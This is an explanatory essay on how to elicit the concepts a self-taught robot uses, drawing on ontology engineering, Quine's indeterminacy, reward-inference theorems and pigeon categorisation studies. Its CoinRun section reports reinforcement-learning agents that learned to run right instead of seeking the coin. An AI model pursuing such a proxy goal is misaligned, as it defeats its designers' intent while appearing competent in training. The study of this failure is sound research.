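# How to find out which concepts a learning robot uses, and what its uninfluenced behaviour would be

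## What is a robot's ontology, and why would anyone need to extract it?

An agent's ontology is the set of kinds of things, properties and relations that it distinguishes when it perceives, predicts and acts. A person who walks into a kitchen, for example, tells cups from plates and full cups from empty ones, and behaves accordingly. A robot also has an ontology if its behaviour depends in some regular way on its surroundings. For a long time nobody had to extract a robot's ontology, because engineers chose the categories and programmed them in. But a robot that learns by trial and error from its own sensors may sort the world in ways that nobody specified or recorded. Elicitation means finding out what those ways are by observing the robot, testing it, querying it or inspecting its internals.

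### One word, three meanings

Some of the difficulty comes from the word "ontology", which philosophers use for a field of study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ontology and Information Systems* gives the usual definition, "the study of what there is", and adds that a philosophical ontology aims to identify the fundamental constituents of reality, the categories they fall into and the relations between them.

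Computer scientists borrowed the word "ontology" for something they build. Gruber (2009), in *Ontology (Definition)*, calls it "an artifact that is designed for a purpose", which is to model knowledge about some domain. He also repeats his much-cited definition from the early 1990s, that an ontology is an "explicit specification of a conceptualization". Guarino (1998), in *Formal Ontology and Information Systems*, defines it more exactly as a vocabulary plus a set of explicit assumptions about what the words mean, usually in the form of a logical theory. The words appear in the theory as predicates, which are yes-or-no properties or relations. For example, "is a cup" describes one thing, while "contains" relates two. The simplest theories are just hierarchies, with mugs under cups and cups under containers. Richer ones add axioms to rule out interpretations that the author did not intend.

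Roboticists have written many such ontologies. The IEEE, the engineers' professional body, issued one as Standard 1872 in 2015. *Ontology-Grounded World Models for Failure Diagnosis and Closed-Loop Repair in Physical AI* (2026) describes its core, CORA, as a vocabulary for robotics and automation. A later standard, 1872.2 of 2021, covers autonomous robots. In *The need for the multiple robots ontology*, Olivares-Alarcos, Pignaton de Freitas and colleagues judge that current ontologies, including 1872.2, provide a foundation for collaborating groups of robots but are insufficient on their own. Other robot ontologies draw on general-purpose systems of categories such as DOLCE, the Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering. *An Ontology for Unified Modeling of Tasks, Actions, Environments, and Capabilities* (2025) lists DOLCE among the foundational models available to the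 field.

None of these documents is the robot's own ontology in the sense of the opening paragraph. Gruber (1995), in *Toward Principles for the Design of Ontologies Used for Knowledge Sharing*, came close to that sense when he wrote that every knowledge-level agent commits to some conceptualization, "explicitly or implicitly". Only the implicit commitments need eliciting. Gruber's encyclopedia entry explains how they can differ from the explicit ones within a single machine. A written ontology works as an interface. An agent's inputs and outputs must be consistent with the ontology's definitions, but the agent need not encode its knowledge in those terms internally.

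A robot can have a correct written ontology and act on something else. Suppose a kitchen robot steers round a chair. When its owner asks why, the reporting software looks up the written ontology and answers that a chair is an obstacle. But the network that did the steering may have responded only to a patch of the image that was growing fast. Every statement the robot makes is consistent with its written ontology, yet the owner has learned nothing about why it steered. This is an ordinary possibility in current robotics, where systems such as RT-1, OpenVLA and π0 use learned models to turn camera images into movement. *Ontology-Grounded World Models for Failure Diagnosis and Closed-Loop Repair in Physical AI* takes its ontology from the task specification and the state of the simulator. That is sensible for diagnosing failures, but it doesn't show which categories a learned controller has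 formed.

### Borgo's self-taught robots

Stefano Borgo, an ontologist at the Laboratory for Applied Ontology of Italy's national research council, asked what follows when no human supplies a robot's categories. *Ontological challenges to Cohabitation with Self-taught Robots* (Borgo, 2020) opens with a delivery robot that stops in a narrow street to let a pedestrian pass, because its makers built it to give way. Borgo then imagines meeting a robot that nobody trained to be around people.

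Borgo defines a self-taught robot as one that learns to cope with its environment without humans having the capability, or even the opportunity, to control how it learns or evolves. This definition leaves some cases unclear. In his published review of the submitted draft, Christoph Schlieder asked whether choosing a neural network architecture already counts as control, and whether a truly self-taught robot would also have to engineer itself. In the accepted manuscript, Borgo treats both self-taught and self-engineered robots as extreme cases that serve as examples. He writes that his observations also apply to robots that humans built and trained but cannot fully see into, such as those that run on neural networks. This extension matters more than the definition because such robots already exist, whereas fully self-taught robots are, as Schlieder remarked, an anticipated problem.

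Borgo distinguishes a situation from a scenario. A situation is the layout of the world around an agent, within the stretch of space and time in which its sensors can perceive and its actuators can act. A scenario is what a given agent makes of that situation. In his example, several objects in an enclosed area sit facing another object that emits loud sounds in their direction. One observer takes this situation for an academic seminar, another for a theatre rehearsal, and a third for a gathering of zombies under alien control. People use a great deal of shared background to settle on an acceptable interpretation, and a robot may share little of it.

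Applied ontologists such as Schlieder hope to integrate information from different sources because they assume that humans ultimately produced all of it and can, at least in principle, learn one another's categories. Schlieder argued that this assumption fails for robots, which will interpret things differently. An embodied agent learns about the material world through its body, its sensors and its way of processing sensor data, and robots differ from people (and from each other) in all of these. He restated the point in machine learning terms, saying that a human and a robot given the same training data will still generalise differently because their learning mechanisms have different inductive biases, meaning built-in leanings towards some generalisations over others.

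This makes some difference likely but does not show how large it is. Borgo acknowledges this, since he thinks it is unclear how to set up the comparison. He calls his arguments "speculative rather than empirical", and no experiment supports them.

Borgo describes the differences using two levels of ontology. A top-level ontology contains the most general categories in a view of the world, such as object, event and quality. Guarino had already proposed that large communities of users agree on a single top-level ontology so that their more specialised vocabularies would fit together. Borgo ties the top level to what the robot can sense, how it can reason and what it can do. An agent-level ontology is one agent's specialisation of a top-level ontology, shaped by its past dealings with the world. Two robots of the same model might share their most general categories but differ in detail because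 one has worked in a warehouse and the other in an orchard. Robots with quite different bodies might differ even at the top level, where Guarino hoped for agreement. For example, one of Borgo's invented robots has no category of events.

Borgo considers only robots that match behaviour, scenarios, goals and actions fairly coherently, and that develop a similar understanding when they have similar hardware and live in comparable environments. He does not require them to be predictable, but some regularity is necessary, because a machine that treated the same crate differently every time for no reason would have no categories to find. The project also does not depend on robots having an inner life, since Borgo uses "understanding" broadly enough to cover building a model or attributing a behaviour.

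He does not discuss how to elicit these ontologies, setting that aside in a parenthesis as a related problem. Boyan Brodaric, the other reviewer, listed elicitation among the questions the paper raises.

Borgo's submitted draft also raised a baseline problem. To say how far something influences a robot, one has to compare the robot's actual behaviour with "a non-influenced behavior", and it is unclear what that behaviour is. Brodaric asked Borgo to explain the sentence that mentioned it, and the sentence does not appear in the accepted manuscript.

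### How ontologists see the question now

Two years after the paper on self-taught robots, Borgo took the opposite approach with Ferrario and Masolo. In *Towards an ontological core for cognitively justified robots* (2022), they argue that robots meant for everyday dealings with people should organise information in ways that match human understanding, and that ontologies modelled on human cognition can help engineers build them. If a robot used such an ontology at every level, elicitation would be unnecessary, because the designers would know its categories in advance. But as Gruber's point about interfaces shows, a learned controller underneath the supplied ontology may draw other distinctions.

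Pomarlan, Nolte, Olivares-Alarcos and co-authors including Borgo discuss both sides in a 2026 position paper in *Applied Ontology*. They begin with a reason to think that ontologists have nothing to offer robotics: perception and movement seem to rest on tacit knowledge, which people have but cannot put into words, so robots must learn it from data, and no written list of categories will help.

The paper argues otherwise, partly because of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that now supply robots with descriptions and plans. These models give an answer for almost any situation, but only an approximate one. For example, a language model asked to bring someone a drink may plan to use a cup because kitchens usually have them, even though this kitchen has none. Formal reasoning over a written ontology would catch the error.

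One of their examples compares a written ontology with a robot's working responses. A robot that shares a workspace with a person must sometimes stop at once, and it may do so using raw data directly from a camera or distance sensor. If a supervisor later wants to know how often the robot changed its plan because of a collision risk, the robot needs a category of risk events, which an ontology can help provide. The stop and the report need not use the same categories, even though they concern the same incident.

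Pomarlan and colleagues think it quite possible that an autonomous robot will have to construct some of its concepts on the fly, defining types and roles as the situation demands. Ontologists would then have to give the robot a correct way of updating its conceptual structure, instead of a correct structure. They also ask whether anyone can be sure that non-human agents will form ontologies compatible with human ones, and they worry about a conceptual structure that is "opaque to anyone but the agent using it".

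They still describe these challenges as speculative but plausible, though they cite work in which robots with foundation models already learn predicates beyond those their designers supplied. They advise colleagues to gain hands-on experience with robot perception and decision-making, so that the ontologies those colleagues write include the robot's perspective. This is good advice for writing ontologies, but it is not a procedure for reading the ontology a robot already has.

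### Some crates in a storeroom

Suppose a robot in a storeroom has taught itself to move crates, but leaves some of them alone. Its sensors register colour, weight and temperature. According to a record of its behaviour, every crate it has left was red, heavy and warm, and no crate it has moved had any of these properties.

The robot's policy is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, for each history of observations. The robot learned this rule, and nobody can read it off as a sentence. The robot may also have a world model, which is whatever in an agent makes it possible to predict the consequences of its actions, for instance that lifting a crate above a certain weight will tip the robot over. A world model differs from an ontology, though the two overlap. Berg-Cross (2026) reports a debate among ontologists in *a bit more on World model versus ontology discussion*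 and suggests that world models are typically more inclusive and dynamic. An ontology might contain the category "heavy crate", while a world model would also have to cover what happens to a particular heavy crate when the gripper closes on it.

As long as the crates are all of the same two kinds, the storeroom manager can predict the robot perfectly without knowing which categories it uses. Then a crate arrives that is red, light and cold. The manager has no record of a crate like this, and another month of the usual deliveries wouldn't provide one. He would expect the robot to move the crate if he knew it responds to weight, and to leave the crate if he knew it responds to colour.

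The same difficulty arises when the manager gives the robot instructions, and it can stay hidden for longer. Suppose he concludes from the record that the robot avoids red, so he has certain fragile crates painted red to keep them in place. If the robot has actually been avoiding warmth, the paint does nothing, and he may not find out until the robot moves a fragile crate that happens to be cold. A shared vocabulary would not be enough to prevent this. Guarino observes that two systems with the same vocabulary may still fail to agree on a piece of information unless they commit to the same conceptualization. Two written ontologies can even overlap when the meanings their users intend do not overlap at all. The manager and the robot could both have "fragile" in their vocabularies and pass every consistency check, yet apply the word to different crates.

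People also have to walk in the storeroom. Borgo writes that to live alongside such robots, or simply to stay out of danger, people need a model of how the robots understand reality and what needs they have. A worker who believes that the robot leaves heavy things alone might park a loaded grey trolley in the aisle and stand behind it. But if the robot goes by colour instead of weight, it will treat the trolley as something to move.

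In each case the manager or the worker has to know which predicate the policy depends on: "is red", "is heavy", "is warm", some combination of these, or something that nobody thought to record. Guarino's definitions help explain why the record falls short. He defines a conceptualization as a triple ⟨D, W, ℜ⟩. D is the domain, here the crates. W is the set of possible worlds, here every way the crates might be. ℜ is a set of conceptual relations, each of which is a function that takes a world and returns the things, or the pairs of things, for which the relation holds in that world. Guarino's example is a set of blocks on a table. The meaning of "above" is the rule that gives the correct list of which block is above which for any arrangement, not just the list for this morning's arrangement.

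"Red", "heavy" and "warm" are three such functions. In every world observed in the storeroom so far, all three have returned the same crates. They would not all return the same crates in a world with a cold red crate, and that world belongs to W even if no such crate has ever arrived. The record contains only sets, which are not enough to identify the functions that make up an ontology. For written ontologies, Guarino found that in general nobody can reconstruct what a language commits its users to from the set of its intended models, because one model may describe a situation common to many different states of affairs. The storeroom manager is in much the same position, though Guarino was writing about logical languages, so his result applies to robots only by analogy.

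One way to distinguish the three predicates is an intervention, which means deliberately changing one factor to see what else changes. An intervention can be outside the robot, as when the manager paints a light, cold crate red and watches what happens, or inside it, as when someone alters a signal in its network and leaves the crate as it is. A researcher can also study the network without changing it by using a probe, a small model trained to predict a chosen property, such as whether the crate in view is warm, from the network's internal activity.

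## Can behaviour alone settle which concepts an agent uses?

Painting a crate red tests one predicate. A manager could run many such tests without opening the robot up, and he might expect to learn everything about its categories if he ran enough of them. Philosophers argued over much the same expectation about foreign speakers in the 1960s and 1970s.

### A word for rabbits

In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist trying to translate a language unrelated to any he knows, a task Quine called radical translation. The linguist has no dictionary or interpreter, so he must rely on what happens around the speakers and how they respond. He notices that people say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. He works out their signs for yes and no, which Quine assumed to be fairly easy, and then says the word himself in various situations to see whether they agree.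 Eventually he is confident that they assent to "gavagai" when a rabbit is in view and dissent otherwise.

The linguist now knows when people accept the sentence, but not what the word applies to. *Gavagai again* (Williams 2008) lists Quine's candidates, which are rabbits, temporal slices of rabbits (a slice being a rabbit during one brief moment) and undetached parts of rabbits. Wherever one of these is present, so are the others, so pointing cannot distinguish them. Asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one might help, since a rabbit lasts for years and a slice does not, but the linguist must first decide which native expression means "same". According to the encyclopedia entry *Quine Willard van Orman 1908*, a question that he translates as asking whether this is the same rabbit as that might equally ask whether this is a rabbit stage from the same series as that. The answers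 fit both translations, so he can keep any reading of "gavagai" if he adjusts his reading of "same".

Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about which reading is correct. In "Ontological Relativity" (1968), he also argued that we can say what objects a theory is about only by translating it into another language that we take for granted.

Donald Davidson took up the problem in the 1970s as radical interpretation. His interpreter has to work out both what a speaker believes and what the speaker's words mean, and each depends on the other. If someone says "gavagai" when a hare runs past at dusk, the word may cover hares, or he may have mistaken the hare for a rabbit. Davidson thought the interpreter can only proceed by assuming that the speaker is rational, with beliefs that are mostly true and coherent by the interpreter's own standards. Philosophers call this the principle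 of charity, and according to *Quine's metametaphysics* it is already significant in *Word and Object*. Charity makes interpretation possible but doesn't guarantee a single result, and Davidson accepted that some indeterminacy would remain.

The manager has less to work with than the linguist had, because a robot without language cannot assent to anything. He can put a crate in front of it and treat leaving or moving the crate as its answer, or he can query it more systematically, for example with the algorithms that learn automata. The robot also has no word for "same", so he has nothing to translate. But a version of the rabbit problem remains. Suppose the robot has failed to move a jammed crate and has stopped trying. Behind a screen, the manager swaps the crate for an identical-looking one that isn't jammed, and the robot still does not try. He can say that the robot takes the new crate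 for the same crate, or for a later stage of the same series. Either way, he will expect the same behaviour in every further test.

That is harmless if he only wants to predict the robot. It is more of a problem for anyone who wants to know the robot's top-level ontology in Borgo's sense, because lasting objects and series of stages are very general categories, and behaviour is poor evidence about those. Behaviour is much better evidence about red, heavy and warm, because these properties can occur separately, as in a cold red crate, whereas a rabbit and its parts always run past together.

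Davidson's difficulty also applies to robots. If the robot leaves a grey crate alone at dusk, it may not be using colour to decide, or it may have misread the colour.

### Counting the rules in the storeroom

With three yes-or-no properties, there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of crate. A rule for the robot assigns "leave" or "move" to each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The manager's record covers only two of the kinds. Either action is possible for each of the other six, so 2⁶ = 64 rules fit the record. Here are four of them.

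| Crate | Leave if red | Leave if heavy | Leave if at least two properties | Leave if an odd number of properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, heavy, warm (on record) | leave | leave | leave | leave |
| None of these (on record) | move | move | move | move |
| Red only | leave | move | move | leave |
| Heavy only | move | leave | move | leave |
| Warm only | move | move | move | leave |
| Red and heavy | leave | leave | leave | move |
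| Red and warm | leave | move | leave | move |
| Heavy and warm | move | leave | leave | move |

Each test with a new kind of crate halves the number of possible rules, so six more tests reduce 64 rules to one. This assumes that the robot always treats a given kind the same way and does not change its habits during the tests.

If the manager were sure that the robot goes by exactly one of the three properties, he would need only two tests to find out which. But suppose that the robot actually leaves crates in place when they have at least two of the properties. It moves a crate that is only red and another that is only heavy, so he wrongly concludes that it goes by warmth. Like Davidson's principle of charity, his assumption lets him conclude more from the same evidence, but it can also mislead him.

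Without such assumptions, the number of tests needed grows quickly with the number of properties. Ten yes-or-no properties give 1,024 kinds of crate, so a manager who had seen two of them would need 1,022 more tests.

The count also covers only the properties on his list. Suppose that all eight results fit "leave if red", but his red paint is glossy and his other paints are matt. Once he adds gloss to the list, there are 16 kinds of crate, and he has tested eight. The other eight leave 2⁸ = 256 rules open, as many as there were before the first test.

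Even a complete and correct rule for a robot's behaviour does not show which concepts the robot uses, because robots with different concepts can follow the same rule. A robot that leaves crates that are red or heavy may have two categories, one category that covers both sorts of crate, or eight categories with an action stored for each. All three robots would produce the same column in the table. The table also records only whether a robot leaves or moves each crate. A robot that leaves red crates whatever they weigh may still distinguish heavy from light when it decides how hard to grip.

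### What every possible test could show

A better definition would use everything the robot does. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, provide one. A history is the sequence of observations and actions up to the present. Two histories h and h′ count as the same if

Pr(future actions | future observations, h) = Pr(future actions | future observations, h′)

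for every possible sequence of future observations. The robot does not see into the future. The definition compares how it would respond, step by step, whatever came next. A single test fixes a finite sequence of observations and asks how probable a given sequence of actions is, and histories that agree on all such tests form one group, called a causal state.

The words "every possible sequence" matter because some distinctions affect behaviour only later. Suppose the robot drives past a warm crate one morning and a cold one the next, without reacting to either. If it would later detour around the warm crate's shelf in the dark, the two mornings belong in different groups, even though the robot behaved identically on both.

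*Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) proves that this grouping is the unique smallest one that keeps full predictive power. Any other grouping that predicts equally well only subdivides it. This helps elicitation, because complete behaviour then fixes a minimum set of distinctions. If two histories lead to different behaviour at any later point, the robot must have registered the difference.

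But behaviour sets no maximum. In *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions* (2025), translating the policy of a deterministic agent with a memory into a mathematical description of its behaviour and back gives a different policy that behaves identically. Behaviour also doesn't show what the internal states are like. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) describes how machines with different internal states can produce the same pattern of inputs and outputs. In one of these machines, the states correspond to Bayesian beliefs, which are probabilities that the machine revises as evidence comes in. The manager therefore cannot tell from behaviour whether the robot estimates how likely a crate is to be warm or does something else that makes it act the same way.

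Behaviour cannot reveal a distinction that never affects what the robot does. The robot's network might register the maker's label on every crate but never use it, and only someone who inspected the network would find out. "Never" is a hard condition to meet while the robot is still learning, though, because it also covers how the robot responds to future lessons. If the robot later learned unusually fast to avoid one maker's crates, the label would have affected its behaviour after all.

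Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards, has a related idea called state abstraction. An abstraction is a function that maps the detailed states of a problem to coarser ones, so that an agent can ignore irrelevant details. *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) brings together earlier definitions for Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard mathematical model of such problems. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises five types, which differ in what they preserve. The policy-preserving type keeps only the best action, so it can merge any two states that share the same best action.

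Walsh and colleagues give the example of a small grid world with four variables: two for position, X and Y, plus a colour and a counter. To preserve the best action, the agent needs only X. To preserve the value of that action as well, it needs X and Y, and to preserve the value of every action it also needs colour. Which properties matter therefore depends on what the abstraction is for. Walsh and colleagues also report that planning with the abstraction that preserves only the best action can lead to a worse policy. That abstraction keeps everything needed to state the best policy, but it can group together states that have the same best action and different values.

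The manager who sorts crates into "left" and "moved" is using something like this abstraction. He can use it to predict what the robot does now, but not what the robot would do with a new task. He is also worse off than the theorists, because their abstractions concern the best policy for a known reward, while he has only the policy the robot happens to have learned.

Nobody can try every continuation. Baltieri and colleagues therefore define a restricted version of their models that covers only the continuations that can occur when this agent interacts with this environment. If the storeroom receives only its two usual kinds of crate, a robot that relies on colour and a robot that relies on warmth have the same restricted model.

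A model can be much simpler if it only has to cover the actions an agent actually takes. In one example, an environment has a hidden state of 0 or 1. One action resets the state at random, the other holds it fixed, and the agent gets noisy readings of it. A model that covers all possible actions needs infinitely many states, because longer and longer runs of holding produce infinitely many different beliefs about the hidden state. But the controller in the example never holds more than twice in a row, so finitely many states are enough to model the environment under that controller. A compact model that fits a record perfectly may therefore describe only what this agent and this environment do together.

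*On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* (2026) defines behavioural equivalence up to a tolerance ε and relative to the selected test inputs, which is closer to what an experimenter can establish. For example, a manager who has run forty tests can say that two histories look alike on those tests, to within some margin.

### The coin at the end of the level

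Trained agents do run into the storeroom problem. A well-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of each level and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 automatically generated levels for 200 million time steps. Each level had a coin at its right-hand end, next to a wall, and the only reward was 10 points for the coin. The coin, the wall and the right-hand end therefore always occurred together, as red, heavy and warm do in the storeroom. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agents could reach. The agents still coped well with the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of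 the level. The paper uses the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases like this, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues something other than the reward.

The agent might have been heading right or heading for the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept going right. This case is unusually clean because the network had no memory and saw one image at a time, so the current frame was the only part of its history that could affect its actions.

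They ran a similar test in a maze with an agent that had learned to find a yellow diagonal line. It chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. The agent was going by colour more than by shape.

It is harder to say whether the CoinRun agent took any notice of the coin. A later paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the training and found that the agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline that only moved and jumped to the right at random. The paper suggests that the difference of 3.63 percentage points may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Even an agent with no interest in coins could have a category of coins, since it could recognise them without pursuing them.

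Langosco and colleagues found that agents were much better at going for the coin when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level were enough for an agent to find coins anywhere. These were small networks in a simple game, so the experiments give little idea of how often today's systems make such mistakes. But they show that an agent can perform well throughout training while relying on the wrong property, and that an easily run test can expose the mistake.

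### Goals and mistakes

Langosco and colleagues assumed that the agent was good at achieving its goal, and so inferred that the goal was to move right. Someone else could say that the agent's goal was the coin and that it was very bad at finding coins in new places.

Langosco and colleagues formalise their supposition by comparing the probability of a path if it came from an agent pursuing some goal with its probability if it came from a "device", a table of responses. In a small grid world, a simulated path that headed for the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent. The probability was 0.0674 for a path that wandered at random until it hit a memorised route. The calculation requires prior probabilities for all possible goals, and they admit that useful priors are generally hard to define.

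McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, question whether it is possible in principle to tell agents from non-agents from behaviour alone. They prove that every deterministic policy is uniquely best for some combination of environment and goal, and in general there are many such combinations.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more damaging result. They were thinking of machines that try to infer what humans want, but the proof doesn't require the subject to be human. Let π be the subject's policy and R a reward function, which gives a number for each action in each state. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, and includes the subject's biases and errors. A pair (p, R) explains the behaviour if p(R) = π. They proved that for any policy π and any reward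 function R, there is a planner p such that (p, R) explains the behaviour, because p can be the planner that produces π whatever the reward. More observation does not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy.

Suppose the manager has completed his table and the robot leaves only the red crates in place. Its goal may be to leave red crates alone, and it may be good at this. Its goal may instead be to leave warm crates alone, with the robot wrongly treating redness as a sign of warmth. Or its goal may be to move the red crates and leave the rest, but it always picks the worst action available. The warmth explanation is the troubling one for elicitation because it adds warmth to the robot's ontology, which the colour explanation does not.

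All three explanations predict the same behaviour towards every crate, so a worker in the aisle needn't care which is right. Their predictions differ when somebody changes the robot. If a technician fits a better temperature sensor, a robot that was mistaking red for warm might start to move cold red crates, while a robot that went by colour would carry on as before.

Even cleverer interventions would tell the manager which concept the robot uses only if he assumed something about its competence. Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a poker player, Alice, who holds a strong hand against Bob and decides to call rather than fold. She may want his money and expect to win, judging by the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose because he has been playing so confidently. They grant that in practice people could tell by watching her on other occasions, such as when she knew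 what Bob held. But those people would be assuming that she acts sensibly on what she knows. Likewise, if the robot leaves a red crate that its sensors clearly register as cold, the manager will say that it goes by colour, because he assumes that a robot concerned with warmth would use its temperature reading. With a strong enough assumption, interventions can reveal a lot. If the subject always acts optimally, observing it across a full range of environments settles its reward function, apart from changes of scale that don't affect its preferences.

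Another possible solution is to prefer simpler explanations of the robot's behaviour. This favours the rule "leave if red" over "leave if an odd number of properties", but it doesn't help to decide between red, heavy and warm. Also, what is simple in the manager's vocabulary may not be simple for the robot's network.

Simplicity is a worse guide to an agent's goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest program that produces a given planner p and reward function R. For any sensible pair (p, R), the reversed pair (−p, −R) gives exactly the same behaviour, because −p treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. The program for the reversed pair is hardly any longer. A pair with no goal, whose planner just carries out the policy, is among the simplest explanations of the behaviour. These results hold for any programming language in which a few basic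 operations are short, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue is true of any reasonable language.

They also conjecture that the true account of a human being is more complicated than these degenerate ones, because human biases are intricate. That conjecture might not apply to a robot with a simple goal and a standard planning algorithm, but the result about reversed goals still would.

Knowledge of the training process looks more promising, since people who study humans have nothing comparable. In CoinRun, someone who knew only the reward would have said that the agent was after the coin, but knowing that the coin never moved during training would have shown them that "go right" earned just as much. Training records therefore help narrow down the rules the agent might be following. They are less help in telling goals from mistakes, because the rewards depended on what the agent did, and the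 same policy would have earned the same rewards under either explanation.

To choose between those, we would need to know which internal mechanisms a given network and learning algorithm tend to produce. Langosco and colleagues expected agents to favour substitutes for the intended goal that are easier to learn or bring more frequent rewards, but left the question of which are most likely to future work. For Borgo's self-taught robots, there may not even be records of the learning, since nobody controlled it and perhaps nobody observed it.

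## How can experiments reveal the categories an agent responds to?

If nobody kept records of a robot's learning, experiments are needed to find out which categories it uses. Psychologists have long had the same problem with animals, which cannot describe their categories. Many of the psychologists' methods would also work on robots, although people would have the same disagreements about what the results mean.

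### Pigeons and photographs

The simplest method has two stages. First, an experimenter rewards an animal for responding to some items and not to others, until it treats the two groups differently. The animal may have memorised every item, so the experimenter then runs a transfer test, presenting items the animal has never seen. If it sorts these correctly too, it must be using something they share with the old ones.

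In 1964 Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland trained pigeons to peck at photographs that contained people and not at other photographs. *Determining When Birds Perceive Correspondence Between Pictures and Objects* (Weisman and Spetch, 2010) reports that the pigeons did this whatever the people wore and wherever they appeared in the picture. The birds also sorted new photographs. *Visual categories and concepts in the avian brain* (Pusch, Clark and colleagues, 2022) quotes Herrnstein and Loveland's conclusion that an animal "readily forms a broad and complex concept" when a situation demands one.

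Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, repeated the experiment with trees, bodies of water and one particular woman, using at least 1,600 pictures for each. Each session had 80 slides, about half of which showed the object in question. Pecking at those slides sometimes produced food, while pecking at the others only kept the slide on the screen for longer. After about 75 sessions, eleven pigeons had ten sessions in which every picture was new.

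The researchers measured success by the probability that a pigeon pecked faster at a picture with the object than at one without it. A pigeon that pecked at random would score 0.5, and one that never made a mistake would score 1. The average was 0.853 for trees and 0.790 for both water and the woman. The pigeons did about as well on new pictures as in sessions that mixed old and new.

The pigeons' mistakes are also informative. In the experiment with the woman, most of the pigeons correctly rejected a picture of her husband wearing her scarf and another of a different woman in her apartment. But at least three of the four wrongly accepted a picture of her child, who had occasionally appeared with her in the rewarded pictures. Their category may therefore have differed slightly from the one the experimenters intended, "this woman".

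Herrnstein and colleagues also worried that the birds might be using something outside the pictures, such as a flicker of light or the sound of a switch. They therefore chose one set of new pictures that people would find easy and another that people would find hard. On the hard set, nine of the eleven pigeons fell almost to chance. A stray sound would have been just as useful when the tree was further away, so the pigeons were probably looking at the pictures. One bird did equally well on both sets, so the test couldn't show whether it was using the pictures or something else.

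### Concepts or simpler cues

It is harder to say what the pigeons were responding to in the pictures. Herrnstein and colleagues could not find any feature that all the trees shared. Some trees were neither green nor leafy. A stalk of celery was both, yet at least three of the four pigeons treated it as a non-tree. The researchers suggested that pigeons respond to clusters of features, with no single feature being necessary or sufficient.

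A later model by Soto and Wasserman shows that categorising pictures might take only a simple mechanism. As Pusch and colleagues describe it, the model breaks each picture into visual elements, some shared by most members of a category and others found in only one picture. Each element has a connection to a response. When the model wrongly predicts a reward, it adjusts the connections in proportion to the error, so elements that predict reward well come to control the response. The model reproduces most of what pigeons do in categorisation tasks, although its only representation of a tree is these weighted elements.

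Some of the disagreement is about the word "concept". Pusch and colleagues reserve it for groups whose members need not look alike, such as things that all have the same consequences, and call what Herrnstein and Loveland's pigeons learned a perceptual category. But which features the animal uses is a factual question, and a successful transfer test may not settle it. In *The Person Concept in Monkeys (Cebus apella)*, D'Amato and Van Sant (1988) found that after experience with 20 to 100 examples, seven monkeys could sort new slides into those with and without people the first time they saw them. Yet later researchers cite this study as a case where a single feature, the colour red, determined the classification.

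A picture that seems new to the experimenter may not be very new to the animal. In an experiment described in *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?*, pigeons trained on a matching task with red and green did reasonably well when tested with yellow and blue. Pigeons tend to treat yellow as similar to red and blue as similar to green, so they may have been responding to the new colours as they had to the old ones, without having learned a general rule about matching.

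Weisman and Spetch go further and doubt that pigeons usually see the photographs as pictures of anything. Photographs and screens are made for human eyes, which have three types of colour receptor, while birds have at least four. They cite work by Troje, Huber and others in which pigeons told male from female model faces by surface texture rather than shape. They argue that if a bird is sorting flat patterns by texture, it hardly matters that the patterns look like faces to us.

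Weisman and Spetch themselves say the best evidence against this view comes from Aust and Huber, who trained one group of pigeons with pictures of people whose heads were missing or hidden, and another with pictures of people without hands. They then showed each group the part missing from its training pictures. Pigeons that had learned only the visible features should have had no reason to treat that part as belonging to a person, but the birds responded more to it than to shapeless patches of skin. In a follow-up, pigeons that had grown up without seeing human heads showed no such preference, so the birds with ordinary experience had apparently connected the pictures with real people.

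It is useful to test a robot for knowledge that its training pictures could not have supplied. For example, a robot that has handled real crates, but has seen photographs only of their fronts, could be tested with a photograph of the back of one. If it responds correctly, it probably takes the photographs to show crates.

### Setting cues against each other

In a cue-conflict test, two features that normally go together point to different answers. The maze test in the previous section was one, since the agent had to choose between the right colour and the right shape. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues tested image-recognition networks by setting texture against shape.

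Castro, Albrecht-Buehler and Wasserman (2026), in *Focused and distributed*, designed a categorisation task for pigeons that shows how much control an experimenter can have. Each pattern consists of five coloured circles and belongs to category A or category B. One circle always has the colour for the pattern's category. Of the other four, three match the pattern's category and one matches the other category. A pigeon can therefore get every training pattern right by watching the one reliable circle or by following the majority of the other four.

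The test patterns distinguish these strategies. Some combine the reliable circle from A with mostly B colours elsewhere, so a bird that watches the reliable circle answers A and a bird that follows the majority answers B. Other patterns leave out either the reliable circle or everything else. During testing, Castro and colleagues rewarded the pigeons whichever answer they gave, because rewarding only one answer would have taught the birds how to treat the new patterns.

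In an earlier experiment by Castro's group, pigeons seemed to spread their attention over several features, even though one feature was always reliable and the other six were less so.

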